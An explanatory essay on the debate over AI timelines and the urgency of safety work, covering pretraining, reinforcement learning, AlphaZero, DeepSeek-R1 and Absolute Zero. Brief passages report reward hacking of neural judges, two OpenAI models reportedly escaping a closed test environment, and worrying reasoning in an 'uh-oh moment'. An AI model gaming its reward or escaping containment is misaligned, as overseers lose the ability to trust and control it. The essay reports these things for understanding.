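# Does rapid progress in self-supervised and reinforcement learning make AI safety work urgent?

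## What the dispute is about and how it began

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence doing what people intend. Since about 2015, researchers have disagreed about how urgent it is. Some think that AI can become competent quickly, because it can learn from raw data, practise in simulators and improve through reward, and that safety research therefore cannot wait. Others think advanced AI is decades away, because it still lacks essential abilities or because the physical world will slow progress. A third group thinks the timing matters less, because the work should begin now in either case.

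### The three ingredients

Most of the systems in this dispute are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers. Training means adjusting those numbers. In self-supervised learning, the network, or model, has to predict hidden or upcoming parts of its data. A person can do the same exercise by covering the last word of a sentence, guessing it and then looking, and needs no teacher because the answer is on the page. The data can also be video. The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook AI Chief Pushes the Technology’s Limits* (2020) describes models that learn from overhead footage of traffic to predict how every car will move relative to one in the middle. Developers of language models call the first and broadest stage of their work, in which a model learns to predict text in this way, pretraining.

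In a set of slides, *A Path to AI* (2017), Yann LeCun, then the head of AI research at Facebook, described common sense as largely an ability to fill in blanks. Anyone who reads that Mike picked up his bag and left the room knows without being told that the bag has left too. To predict well across enough sentences, a model has to learn a good deal of this unstated knowledge.

A simulator is a computed environment, such as a board game or a physics engine, in which an AI can practise cheaply and repeatedly. Pilots use flight simulators in the same way, to practise without their mistakes hurting anyone. Checkable tasks, such as writing a formal proof or code with tests, also allow practice without a human examiner, because a program can mark the result right or wrong. A network can also learn to be its own simulator by predicting what will happen after a given action. Researchers call such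 a network a world model. LeCun described planning as a loop in which the system proposes an action, the world model predicts the result, and another component estimates how bad that result would be. The system then takes the action whose predicted result is least bad.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. Behaviour that scores well becomes more likely, just as a dog that gets a biscuit for sitting will sit more often. The biscuit carries very little information. The dog learns only that something it just did was good, and has to work out what.

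### Timelines, human-level AI and safety work

In this debate, a timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level, best given as a probability distribution. For example, PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI* cites an October 2025 study in which AI experts put a 10% probability on very advanced AI by 2027 and 50% by 2047.

Human-level AI means, roughly, AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as skilled people, and many writers use "artificial general intelligence" or AGI for much the same thing. But the exact level varies from author to author, so two people who agree about what existing machines can do may still give dates decades apart. The experts in the 2025 study estimated when AI would perform all tasks better and more cheaply than humans. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* cites an older survey about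 machines able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". This is an easier target, and many researchers gave it a substantial probability within 10 to 40 years.

AI safety work is research and institution-building meant to keep advanced AI systems doing what people intend, and to limit the harm when they do not. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020) quotes Andrew Critch, a researcher who founded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, on the history of the term. He recalled that talk of AI safety started to become normal around 2015 and 2016, and that people worried about human extinction then used the term as a euphemism for that concern. "Safety" may therefore refer to anything from whether a chatbot is polite to whether humanity survives, and some of the dispute comes from this ambiguity. Lead time is how long safety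 work takes to produce results people can rely on.

### The argument in seven steps

The case for urgency usually turns up in pieces. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. Raw data gives broad knowledge cheaply. Text and video exist in enormous quantities, and learning to predict them needs no human labels.
2. Simulators and checkable tasks give practice without limit. A program can play a game or attempt a proof as many times as its owners can pay for.
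3. Reward turns knowledge into skill. Knowing what good moves or good code look like becomes the ability to produce them.
4. Skilled AI speeds up AI research. Systems that write code and run experiments help to build their own successors, a process that goes by the name of bootstrapping.
5. So advanced AI may come soon.
6. Safety work needs lead time.
7. So it is urgent now.

The "may" in step 5 matters because the argument requires only that the probability of an early date be too large to ignore. The argument also assumes that advanced AI would be dangerous without safety work, a substantial claim missing from the list.

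People who think essential abilities are missing mostly grant that prediction, practice and reward each achieve something, but they deny that the three together produce general competence. In their view, steps 1 to 3 describe an impressive but limited machine that is not skilled enough for step 4 to apply, and step 5 fails.

Other critics, who stress the practical obstacles in the physical world, accept step 2 for games and code but deny that the resulting skill carries over to factories or roads. They also doubt step 4, because AI research has to wait for experiments and hardware as well as ideas.

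The third camp doesn't need most of this argument. If safety work takes long enough, and nobody can rule out the machine arriving early, then step 7 holds even for someone whose best guess is 2070. Their case depends on step 6 and on there being useful work to do before anyone has seen the machine.

### How the dispute took shape, 2015 to 2018

Andrew Ng's objection concerned that last condition. Ng had built AI at Google and was by then chief scientist at Baidu, the Chinese search company. Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had been talking about AI wiping out the human race, and an interviewer asked Ng about it in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, published in February 2015. Robohub (2015) pointed its readers to the interview on the 27th. Ng answered that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. People might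 one day be dying of pollution there, he said, but it was "just not productive" to work on it now.

Ng's comparison contains two claims. The first is that evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, though Ng said he did not know. The second is that nobody can tell what useful work would look like that far in advance. Someone could accept either claim without the other. The second is more interesting because it would block step 7 even if step 6 were true.

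Ng offered some evidence that human-level AI was far off. He said it would need "significantly different algorithms", because translation programs had been trained on nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world and still translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction as much. His point about quality was soon out of date, as Google introduced a much better neural translation system in November 2016. The difference in quantity is harder to dismiss, because a program that translates well after training on more text than any human could read in a lifetime is still learning differently from people.

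Ng continued to use the comparison. Fortune (2016) reported that at a San Francisco conference in March 2016, he said he had no objection to committees studying the question but did not want to sit on one. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*, an answer to the same question, he wrote that almost all the value of deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) still came from supervised learning, where people label each example by hand.

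Ng's position in 2026 is largely the same. In February PYMNTS reported his view that AI matching human intelligence is "many decades away". Matching here means being able to do any intellectual task a human can, from learning to drive a truck to writing a doctoral thesis. Ana Maria Constantin's *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (2026) reports that in September he accused the industry of stoking fear for publicity and to shape regulation. In 2023 he had put the odds of AI causing human extinction within a century at about one in 10 million. At those odds the date hardly matters, because Ng rejects the unstated premise that advanced AI poses a real risk of extinction.

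LeCun's contribution began as a reply to claims about AlphaGo, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. After the win, someone concluded in a post on the technology site Slashdot that true AI needed no more big breakthroughs. LeCun called this "completely, utterly, ridiculously wrong", according to Information Age's *DeepMind’s AlphaGo victory not true AI, says Facebook’s AI chief*. He compared intelligence to a cake, with unsupervised learning as the cake itself, supervised learning as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry. He said that researchers could make the icing and the cherry but nobody knew how to make the cake, and that there might be further obstacles nobody had yet noticed.

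LeCun used the analogy again that year at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and revised it in February 2019, according to Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019). "Unsupervised learning" is the wider term for learning from unlabelled data, and most people now call the predictive kind LeCun had in mind "self-supervised learning".

LeCun based the proportions of the cake on how much information each kind of learning provides. According to his slides, reinforcement learning gives a machine a few bits of feedback now and then, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. Supervised learning supplies between 10 and 10,000 bits per example. Predicting the next frames of a video supplies millions, though LeCun warned that these bits are unreliable. He supported the argument with a calculation by Geoffrey Hinton, a fellow pioneer of neural networks. The brain has about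 10^14 synapses, the connections that change as it learns, and a human life lasts about 10^9 seconds, so a brain would need about 100,000 pieces of information every second to settle all its connections. Rewards such as food or school marks provide far less than that, and Hinton concluded that only perception could supply enough.

LeCun's cake analogy could support either long or short timelines. In 2016 it was a reason to expect slow progress, because the main ingredient was missing. The slides add that reinforcement learning without a world model works in games but "doesn't really work in the real world". In April 2017 a Wall Street Journal headline reported LeCun's view that machines were decades away from matching the human brain. Yet LeCun had also named what was missing, and Robohub's *Yann LeCun* (2016), the announcement of a talk he gave that November, describes learning from raw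 video or text as the challenge of "the next several years". Anyone who accepted the analogy had to expect shorter timelines once researchers solved that problem. How much shorter would depend on obstacles nobody had noticed, which the analogy does not help identify.

Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI and later the chief executive of Anthropic, replied to Ng's claim that there was nothing useful to do. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017) summarises his reasoning. An intelligent system predicts, acts on its predictions and pursues goals. Researchers had put most of their effort into prediction and action, because goals such as winning at Go or recognising handwriting are easy to specify. Many other goals are harder to specify, and if prediction and action advanced much faster than work on goals, people might reach AGI with little practice at telling a machine what they wanted.

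Amodei's group was already working on this. It had trained systems by asking people which of two short video clips showed better behaviour, and had trained a second model to predict their answers so that the system needed to ask only when it was unsure. This was ordinary machine learning, useful whether or not AGI was near, but Amodei thought it mattered more the sooner AGI might come. If AGI needed many new breakthroughs, he thought, there would probably be time for work on goals to catch up, but if it needed only more scale, the risk was much higher. Amodei was building these systems, and his reasoning follows steps 5 to 7.

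By 2018 the argument had begun to change what people did with their lives. That year, Raymond Arnold published *“Taking AI Risk Seriously” (thoughts by Critch)* on the forum LessWrong. The first half gives Arnold's own views. A later part paraphrases conversations with Critch in the first person, as if Critch were talking, and Arnold does not endorse all of it.

Arnold's own timeline shortened. In 2016 Arnold would have said 25 to 100 years, but two years later ten years seemed plausible, twenty "quite possible" and thirty "quite likely". Arnold had four reasons: neural networks could do a wide variety of tasks, they were mastering games sooner than most people expected, chip-makers were building hardware for them, and programs tended to go from worse than a human to far better within months. AlphaGo Zero, which improved on AlphaGo with a simpler design, weighed heavily in the second reason.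 This argument is thinner than the seven steps and does not include self-supervised learning.

Arnold admitted that an embarrassing share of the estimate came from what respected acquaintances seemed to think, and that they might all have been copying one another. The best opposing case Arnold knew was Sarah Constantin's, that programs able to master any arcade game still showed no sign of understanding concepts or thinking deliberately about them. Arnold replied that even this case implied radical change beginning in a couple of decades, which Arnold did not find very reassuring. A commenter objected that nothing since early 2016 ruled out a temporary boom that would fade when the easy discoveries ran out, and Arnold conceded that the claim should probably be weakened somewhat. Another asked why "AI will be dangerous" was not among the post's claims, and Arnold answered that the post was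 meant for people who already believed it.

Critch, as Arnold paraphrases him, was less specific about dates and more concerned about a shortage of people. He expected "serious changes of some sort" within ten years. Too few people understood both the technical theory and the politics between organisations, so he could not hand over a complicated task and trust that somebody would do it well. He advised would-be donors with three years of savings to quit their jobs, study AI full-time, work out what needed doing and do it. This is more relevant to step 6 than to step 5. Arnold had needed five years just to become able to consider the matter seriously, though this is only one case.

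As of December 2026, AI systems are producing new scientific results, but none yet does nearly all intellectual work as well as skilled people. In *Import AI 480*, a newsletter on AI research, Clark writes that machines that extend human knowledge are fast becoming unremarkable, as machines that recognise objects in pictures did some years ago. His latest example is a start-up that proved a conjecture in quantum physics. Fortune (2026) reports that in July, after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a closed test environment, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist was among those who signed.

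## The case that the three methods together can raise competence quickly

People who expect rapid progress seldom claim that prediction, practice or reward is enough alone. Prediction gives a model broad knowledge but no goal. Reward can supply the goal, but it carries too little information to train a model from scratch, which was LeCun's point about the cherry. Steps 1 to 3 depend on the methods making up for each other's weaknesses, and two short formulas explain most of how they do it.

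### What each kind of training changes

A language model treats text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Pretraining adjusts the model to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

loss(θ) = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

Here θ (theta) stands for all the adjustable numbers in the network, T is the number of tokens in the text, and Σ means adding up over every position t from 1 to T. The actual token at position t is xₜ, and p(…) is the probability the model assigned to it given the tokens before it. Logarithms of probabilities are never above zero, so the minus sign makes the total positive. A token assigned a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum, and a token assigned 1 in 100 adds 4.6. Researchers call the average per token the log-perplexity, or pretraining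 loss. Training software calculates which direction to change each number in θ to lower the loss, changes it slightly, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

The model learns from every token in the text, but the loss formula has no term for truth or success. Accurately predicting a bad proof lowers the loss just as well as accurately predicting a good one.

Reinforcement learning adds the missing term. Its simplest form, the policy gradient, changes the network after each attempt like this:

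θ ← θ + α (R − b) ∇ log p(a | s; θ)

Here s is the situation, such as a board position or a maths question, a is what the model did in it, and R is the reward that followed. The baseline b is the reward that attempts of this kind usually earn. The gradient, ∇, gives the direction in which to change θ so that the log-probability of a rises fastest, and α is a small number that sets the size of the change. If the attempt went better than usual, R − b is positive and the model becomes more likely to repeat a, whereas a worse attempt makes it less likely to do so.

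The two formulas are similar in that both raise the log-probability of some output. In pretraining, that output is what a person wrote, and in reinforcement learning it is what the model itself just did, weighted by how well that turned out. A model trained by reward can therefore become better than any example it has been shown, provided that it sometimes does something good by itself. If every attempt earns zero, the baseline is also zero, so R − b is zero and θ does not change.

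### A task with ten steps

Suppose a task has ten steps, each with 100 options of which only one is right, and the reward comes only when all ten choices are right. A program that chooses at random succeeds with probability 10^-20. At a billion attempts a second, it would need about 3,000 years, on average, to succeed once, and reinforcement learning would have no reward to learn from until then.

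Now give the same task to a pretrained model that was trained on a lot of text about similar tasks and picks the right option 60% of the time at each step. It completes the whole task with probability 0.6^10, or about once in 165 tries, which is often enough for reinforcement learning to start. The gains also multiply across the steps. At 80% a step the model finishes one task in nine, and at 95% it finishes six in ten. A modest improvement at each step can therefore look like a sudden leap to someone who tracks only whether the whole task gets done.

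The example somewhat favors the optimists' case. If the model got each step right 20% of the time, it would complete all ten steps about once in ten million tries. Even at 60% a step, it would be less likely to complete a 100-step task than to complete the original ten steps by acting at random. A head start from pretraining therefore doesn't help on a long task unless the model is already very reliable at each step or gets feedback on its progress along the way. But most real tasks can be done in more than one way, which makes them easier than this one.

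Practice makes 165 tries feasible. If a program can mark each try in a second, the model has its first success within three minutes.

### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

Another way to make sure that a beginner sees some reward is to let it play against an opponent exactly as bad as itself. DeepMind did this in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without studying any human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes its more general successor, AlphaZero, which also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Both programs started with random play. In Go somebody always wins, however badly both sides play, so the program gets some reward from the first game, and its opponent improves as it does.

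AlphaZero's training goes round a loop:

1. The network takes in a position and produces two things: a probability p for each possible move, and an estimate v of how the game will end, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win.
2. A search program then looks ahead, running 800 simulations that favour moves the network rates highly and the search has not yet tried often. The share of visits each move receives becomes a new set of probabilities, π, which is usually better than p.
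3. AlphaZero picks moves for both sides according to π until the game ends with a result z of −1, 0 or +1.
4. Training adjusts the network to bring v closer to z and p closer to π.
5. The adjusted network plays the next games.

For each position, the fourth step lowers this loss:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the error in predicting the result. The second, a sum over the possible moves a, is the same kind of prediction loss as a language model's, except that the target is the search program's choice rather than a person's. The third penalizes large numbers in θ, with a strength set by c. AlphaZero thus learns to predict a version of itself that is slightly better only because it has looked ahead. Looking ahead requires exact knowledge of the rules, which AlphaZero's makers supplied.

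AlphaGo Zero worked a little differently. Its best version so far generated all the practice games, and a newer version took over only after beating it by a margin of 55%. It also exploited the fact that a Go board looks the same rotated or reflected, which is not true of a chess position. AlphaZero managed without either device. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game and tested it in matches of 100 games:

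| Game | Training time | Practice games | Opponent | Result for AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish, a champion chess program | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo, a champion shogi program | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero after three days' training | 60 wins, 40 losses |

AlphaZero surpassed Stockfish at chess after four hours of training and Elmo at shogi in less than two. It independently discovered the twelve most popular human chess openings. It searched much more selectively than Stockfish, examining about 80,000 chess positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

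Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised chips just to generate AlphaZero's practice games, so its nine hours of chess training amount to about five years on one chip. Someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000, and AlphaZero played some 240 times as many. For anyone worried about how soon AI will become competent, the hours matter more than the number of games, since a laboratory can buy more chips.

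Arnold, in *“Taking AI Risk Seriously” (thoughts by Critch)*, thought AlphaGo Zero was significant though not overwhelming evidence that progress can be "faster, simpler, and more surprising". That seems about right. It was excellent evidence for steps 2 and 3, at least in games. But only AlphaZero's method was general. As *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. AlphaZero is also not evidence about step 1, since it learned nothing from raw data.

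### DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek applied a similar idea to a pretrained language model in January 2025. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from a model trained to predict 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. Developers would normally have trained it on thousands of worked solutions written by people before using any reward. Guo's team skipped that stage because they suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit the model. They called the result R1-Zero.

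The reward rule gave equal weight to accuracy and format. An answer earned the accuracy mark if its final result was correct, which a program could check by comparing a number in a box with the known answer or by running code against a set of tests. It earned the format mark if the reasoning appeared between the required tags, but nobody graded the reasoning. The team chose not to use another neural network to judge the answers, because a model in training tends to find ways to get high scores from such a judge without solving the problem, a failure known as reward hacking.

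For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and the training program compared them with one another:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / std

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, the mean is the average reward of the 16, and std is their standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary. The result Aᵢ, called the advantage, replaces R − b in the policy gradient. The following examples leave out the format mark. If four of the 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is right, its advantage is about +3.9, so rare successes are reinforced most strongly. If all 16 are wrong, or all 16 right, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect. Two other parts of the formula keep training steady. One limits how much a single round can change the probability of an answer, and the other penalises the model for drifting too far from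 an earlier version of itself.

A model with a success rate of 0.006, as in the ten-step example, would get at least one right answer in about 9% of such groups. Guo and colleagues used 32 questions in each training step, so about three of them would have produced a right answer to learn from, which is slow but enough to begin. R1-Zero started with a much higher success rate. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, it initially solved 15.6% of the problems at the first attempt. After 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million answers, it solved 77.9%. When it answered each problem 16 times and the most common answer counted, it reached 86.7%. Both scores after training are well above the average for human competitors.

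R1-Zero's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. It began to check its work, notice errors and try other approaches, although nobody had trained it on examples chosen to show these behaviours. Guo and colleagues note in an appendix, however, that the pretraining text held a lot of mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. In their account, pretraining let the model produce plausible candidate solutions and reinforcement learning picked out the good ones, as in the ten-step example. Researchers still dispute whether reinforcement learning creates new ability or only brings out what was already there.

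R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed English and Chinese. To make the finished model, R1, the team alternated more reinforcement learning with training on selected examples. Near the end, they added models that scored answers for helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics (% solved) | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces, competitive programming (percentile) | 80.4 | 96.3 |
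| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science (% correct) | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval, following instructions (% correct) | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing real software (% solved) | 43.2 | 49.2 |

Checkable rewards alone brought the model close to its final score on the AIME. They improved its ability to follow instructions much less, and that ability needed the later stages of training.

Guo and colleagues reported two limits of the method. They could not write a reliable rule for scoring writing, so they used models trained on preferences to judge it, and only for the last 400 steps of the final stage, because more of that training risked reward hacking. Checking answers in software engineering took so long that they had done little reinforcement learning on it, and R1 was not much better there than DeepSeek's previous model. Both problems arose in step 2, because the model could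 practise as much as its makers liked only where its answers could be marked reliably and quickly.

Within those limits, models of this kind have since improved greatly. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who helped create its reasoning models, says they do better on basically any reasoning test the longer they think. In Patel's *Noam Brown* (2026), a September episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he discussed a much larger use of this effect. OpenAI had 10,000 AI agents work together on the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid motion, and they solved it in 88 hours. The agents produced 130 billion tokens, which Patel estimated was equal to about 4,000 years of thinking by one person working normal hours. Unlike AlphaZero's training, this computation went into solving a problem, but it shows how much a laboratory can gain by using more computation once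 a model has the skill.

### Systems that set their own tasks

R1-Zero still needed people to collect questions with known answers. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove that need. They had one language model act as both a proposer, which invents programming exercises, and a solver, which attempts them, and they ran code in Python to check the exercises and the answers.

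Each exercise involves a short program, an input and the resulting output. The solver sees part of this and has to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. The proposer doesn't have to supply the answer, because Python computes it by running the program. Python also rejects programs that crash, use certain risky software packages or give different results on two runs. Zhao and colleagues supplied only one starting example, a program that returns its input.

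The proposer needs a reason to invent useful exercises. The solver tries each one several times, and if its success rate is s, the proposer's reward is:

reward = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − s otherwise

An exercise gets no reward if the solver always or never gets it right. The highest rewards go to exercises the solver gets right only occasionally, so the difficulty should rise as the solver improves. AlphaZero got the same benefit from playing an opponent that was always its equal.

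The team tried this on a model already specialised in code, with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Its average score on three programming tests rose from 56.6 to 61.6. On six mathematics tests it rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although the model had practised only on programs. Its combined average of 50.4 was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 problems selected by people. Larger models gained more, with increases of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

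The last result matters most to the argument about speed, because progress reinforces itself if more capable models gain more from teaching themselves. But three models from one family are weak evidence of a trend. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a much weaker model from another family, gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from a rival method that used human-selected problems. "Zero data" in the paper's subtitle also applies only to the reinforcement stage. Every model had already been through ordinary pretraining, and the proposer could hardly have invented a usable program without it. The Llama model also sometimes produced reasoning that worried the researchers, who called this an "uh-oh moment" and asked for more work on safety.

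The jump in mathematics raises the larger question of how far skill in checkable tasks spreads to other tasks. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, was asked why superintelligence might still not have transformed the world by 2036. He answered that AI might become extremely good at everything people put into a test or a training environment but stay unreliable elsewhere. He thought this unlikely, because researchers already see reinforcement learning generalise in practice.

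### The "Era of Experience"

The fullest statement of the optimistic view is *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an April 2025 essay by David Silver, first author of the AlphaZero paper, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. The essay divides the recent history of AI into three periods. In the era of simulation, programs such as AlphaZero discovered their own knowledge but could do only one thing. In the era of human data, language models could do almost anything competently but had lost the ability to discover knowledge for themselves. In the era of experience, which the essay calls imminent, machines would combine this breadth with the ability to discover.

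They argue that in mathematics, coding and science, developers have used up or will soon use up most of the human data good enough to improve a strong model. Human data also can't contain theorems that nobody has yet proved. A fixed method of generating artificial data won't solve this, because an improving model soon outgrows it. The source of data has to improve as the learner does, and an agent's own experience does this because a more skilful agent gets into more instructive situations.

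Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves theorems in a formal language where a computer can check every line. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, then generated another hundred million through reinforcement learning, a thousand times as many. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

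Silver and Sutton expect four changes as the method spreads beyond mathematics. First, agents will learn over months or years instead of starting afresh with each conversation. Second, they will act on the world directly, through computers, instruments and robots, as well as exchanging text with people. Third, they will reason in ways that need not resemble human thought. Fourth, their reward will come from the consequences of their actions instead of an expert's judgement. At present an expert often judges an answer before anyone has tried it, so the model can never discover something better than the expert can recognise. For example, someone who has eaten a cake is a better source of reward than an expert who has only read the recipe.

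An agent that pursued one such measure blindly would be dangerous, so Silver and Sutton propose a second network that chooses which measures count, depending on what the user wants. For "improve my fitness" it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, then adjust the mixture over time based on the user's satisfaction. They think this would let people fix a badly chosen reward before it did much damage, though they say there is no guarantee. They also accept that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that machines that don't think in human terms may be harder to understand. Two leading advocates of steps 1 to 3 therefore agree that the result would need more safety research.

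The claim that human data is running out is weaker than it sounds, because Silver and Sutton give no measurement to show that progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing". They also qualify the claim that experience doesn't run out. A new drug still needs real trials that nobody can finish overnight, and they suggest that such delays may act as a natural brake on self-improving AI. In the ten-step example, if each attempt took a week in a laboratory, the first success would take about three years. Unlimited experience can still be slow to collect, and AlphaZero and AlphaProof both worked where it was fast.

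### Sutton's doubts about step 1

Sutton believes strongly in learning from reward and practice, but unlike many others who do, he doesn't think pretrained language models are the right place to begin.

In *Richard Sutton*, from September 2025, Patel put to Sutton the standard case that imitation gives a model reasonable ways to approach a problem, so it gets some answers right and experience can then train it further. Sutton disagreed. He said that prior knowledge has to be a first guess at some truth, and that a language model has no goal that would make one reply right and another wrong. It predicts what a person would say, and Sutton denied that this amounts to predicting what will happen. When Patel pointed to models that had won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton replied that mathematics was different because its consequences can be calculated, whereas an agent has to find out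 the consequences of acting in the physical world.

He also argued from history. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he had observed that AI researchers repeatedly built human knowledge into their systems, and that more general methods using more computation repeatedly overtook those systems. He told Patel that starting from human knowledge isn't wrong in principle, but that in practice researchers become attached to it.

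R1-Zero answers the first argument fairly well. A pretrained model may have no goal, but Guo and colleagues gave it one by adding a checker, and its first guesses were right often enough to learn from. R1-Zero cannot settle the historical argument, which is a forecast about which approach will win in the end.

By 2026 Sutton had founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed, and the disagreement had narrowed. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton called language models an amazing scientific breakthrough and put them at "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". Javed said people could do as much pretraining as they wanted. Both men object to freezing the network's weights when the product goes on sale, because it then cannot learn from what happens afterwards.

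They were harsher about artificial training data, which Sutton called "just a big mistake". Javed objected that human experts have to decide which data is good. Absolute Zero partly answers this objection, because it checks answers by running Python and judges difficulty by the solver's own success rate. Sutton objected that the world is immensely more complicated than any program that imitates it, and short Python exercises capture very little of that complexity. He and Javed do want agents to practise in simulators, provided these are world models that the agents can correct from their own experience.

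Sutton doubts step 1, but he does not side with those who expect a long wait. He and Javed hope to have much better methods for continual learning within a couple of years, and he described a single design that could learn everything from small movements to abstract plans as "within reach". If he is right, the laboratories have started in the wrong place, but step 5 could still be true.

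## The case that human-level AI is still decades away

People who think human-level AI is decades away give two reasons. One is that today's methods lack some essential ability that nobody knows how to supply. The other is that the methods may work, but shortages of chips and data, slow experiments and cautious institutions will hold back further progress. It matters which reason a forecast depends on, because a single discovery could supply a missing ability within a year or two but would not remove the need to build power stations.

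### Constantin on concepts

The opposing case that Arnold respected most in 2018 came from two essays. In one, *Strong AI Isn't Here Yet*, Sarah Constantin (2017) argued that if machines matched people within the next century or so, it would be because of a major conceptual breakthrough, since bigger versions of existing networks would not be enough. She meant a breakthrough like backpropagation, the method for working out how much each number in a network contributed to an error.

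Constantin's argument depends on the difference between a percept and a concept. A percept is a cluster of data points that resemble one another, such as all the images that look roughly like a stick figure. A concept stays the same when the data change. Someone who sorts 64 by 64 pixel pictures into "men" and "not men" and then buys a better camera still means the same thing by "man", but a cluster defined by the original pixels would have to be redefined. She thought that general statements require concepts. "All men are mortal" covers men nobody has photographed, and logicians write it with the operator "for all". Nobody knew a general and consistent way to assign probabilities to such statements. A neural network is a simplified probability model, so she reasoned that nobody knew how to make a network learn such statements either.

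Constantin's other essay, *Distinctions in Types of Thought*, starts from the distinction in psychology between effortless and effortful thought. People play a familiar piano piece without effort, but need effort to learn a new one or to check a proof. She guessed that networks were doing only the effortless kind, because they excelled at recognising patterns and learning movements. This fits Ng's rule of thumb, quoted in Gary Marcus's *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second. Constantin added that she was describing the machines of the day and didn't rule out that later ones would think as people do.

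The weak step in this argument is the inference that networks won't learn concepts because we don't understand how concepts work. In April 2017, six weeks after the first essay, OpenAI described a network trained only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked whether the review was favourable, although nobody had labelled any reviews for it during that training. Researchers had also found a direction inside an image-making network that corresponded to glasses, and could use it to add glasses to a face without changing the rest. These are modest concepts, but nobody had built them in. One reader commented on *Distinctions in types of thought* that engineers had built machines that perceive before they understood perception, and would probably do the same with thinking.

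*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge produced the proof with Anthropic's model Claude and announced it in November 2026. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and several independent checking programs accepted it. Mathematics written in Lean often uses "for all" and "there exists", and a proof that took months is hard to describe as effortless.

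Constantin was right that the field would need new designs. The transformer, the type of network behind language models, appeared four months after her first essay. But she had counted new network designs as minor advances, and the general theory of concepts that she thought necessary never arrived. Her question about how a machine would work out for itself what objects are in raw pixels has held up better, because Lean's mathematical library comes with its definitions already written. By 2023, in *Why I Am Not an AI Doomer*, she put more emphasis on agency. She still doubted that existing methods would produce a system with a causal model of the world and goals that stayed the same when its way of representing the world changed.

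### LeCun on what text leaves out

LeCun thinks AI lacks an understanding of the physical world, and that text contains too little information about that world to teach it. In his latest version of the argument, which IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reported on 30 November, he compares the data used to train a large language model with what a child sees. A model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the public text on the internet. At about three bytes each, that is roughly 100 terabytes, which would take a person thousands of years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, for a total of 115 terabytes. Since a small child has seen as much data as the largest model has read, LeCun concludes that nobody will ever reach human-level AI by training on text alone.

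The sum is right, but bytes are a poor measure of how much a learner gets from its data. Most of what reaches the eye repeats what arrived a moment earlier, and people blind from birth grow up intelligent on far fewer bytes. LeCun answers that repetition helps, because a signal with no regularities would leave nothing to predict. His argument makes video a promising source of training data, but doesn't show that text is inadequate. Leading models now also train on images and video, so "text alone" no longer describes them.

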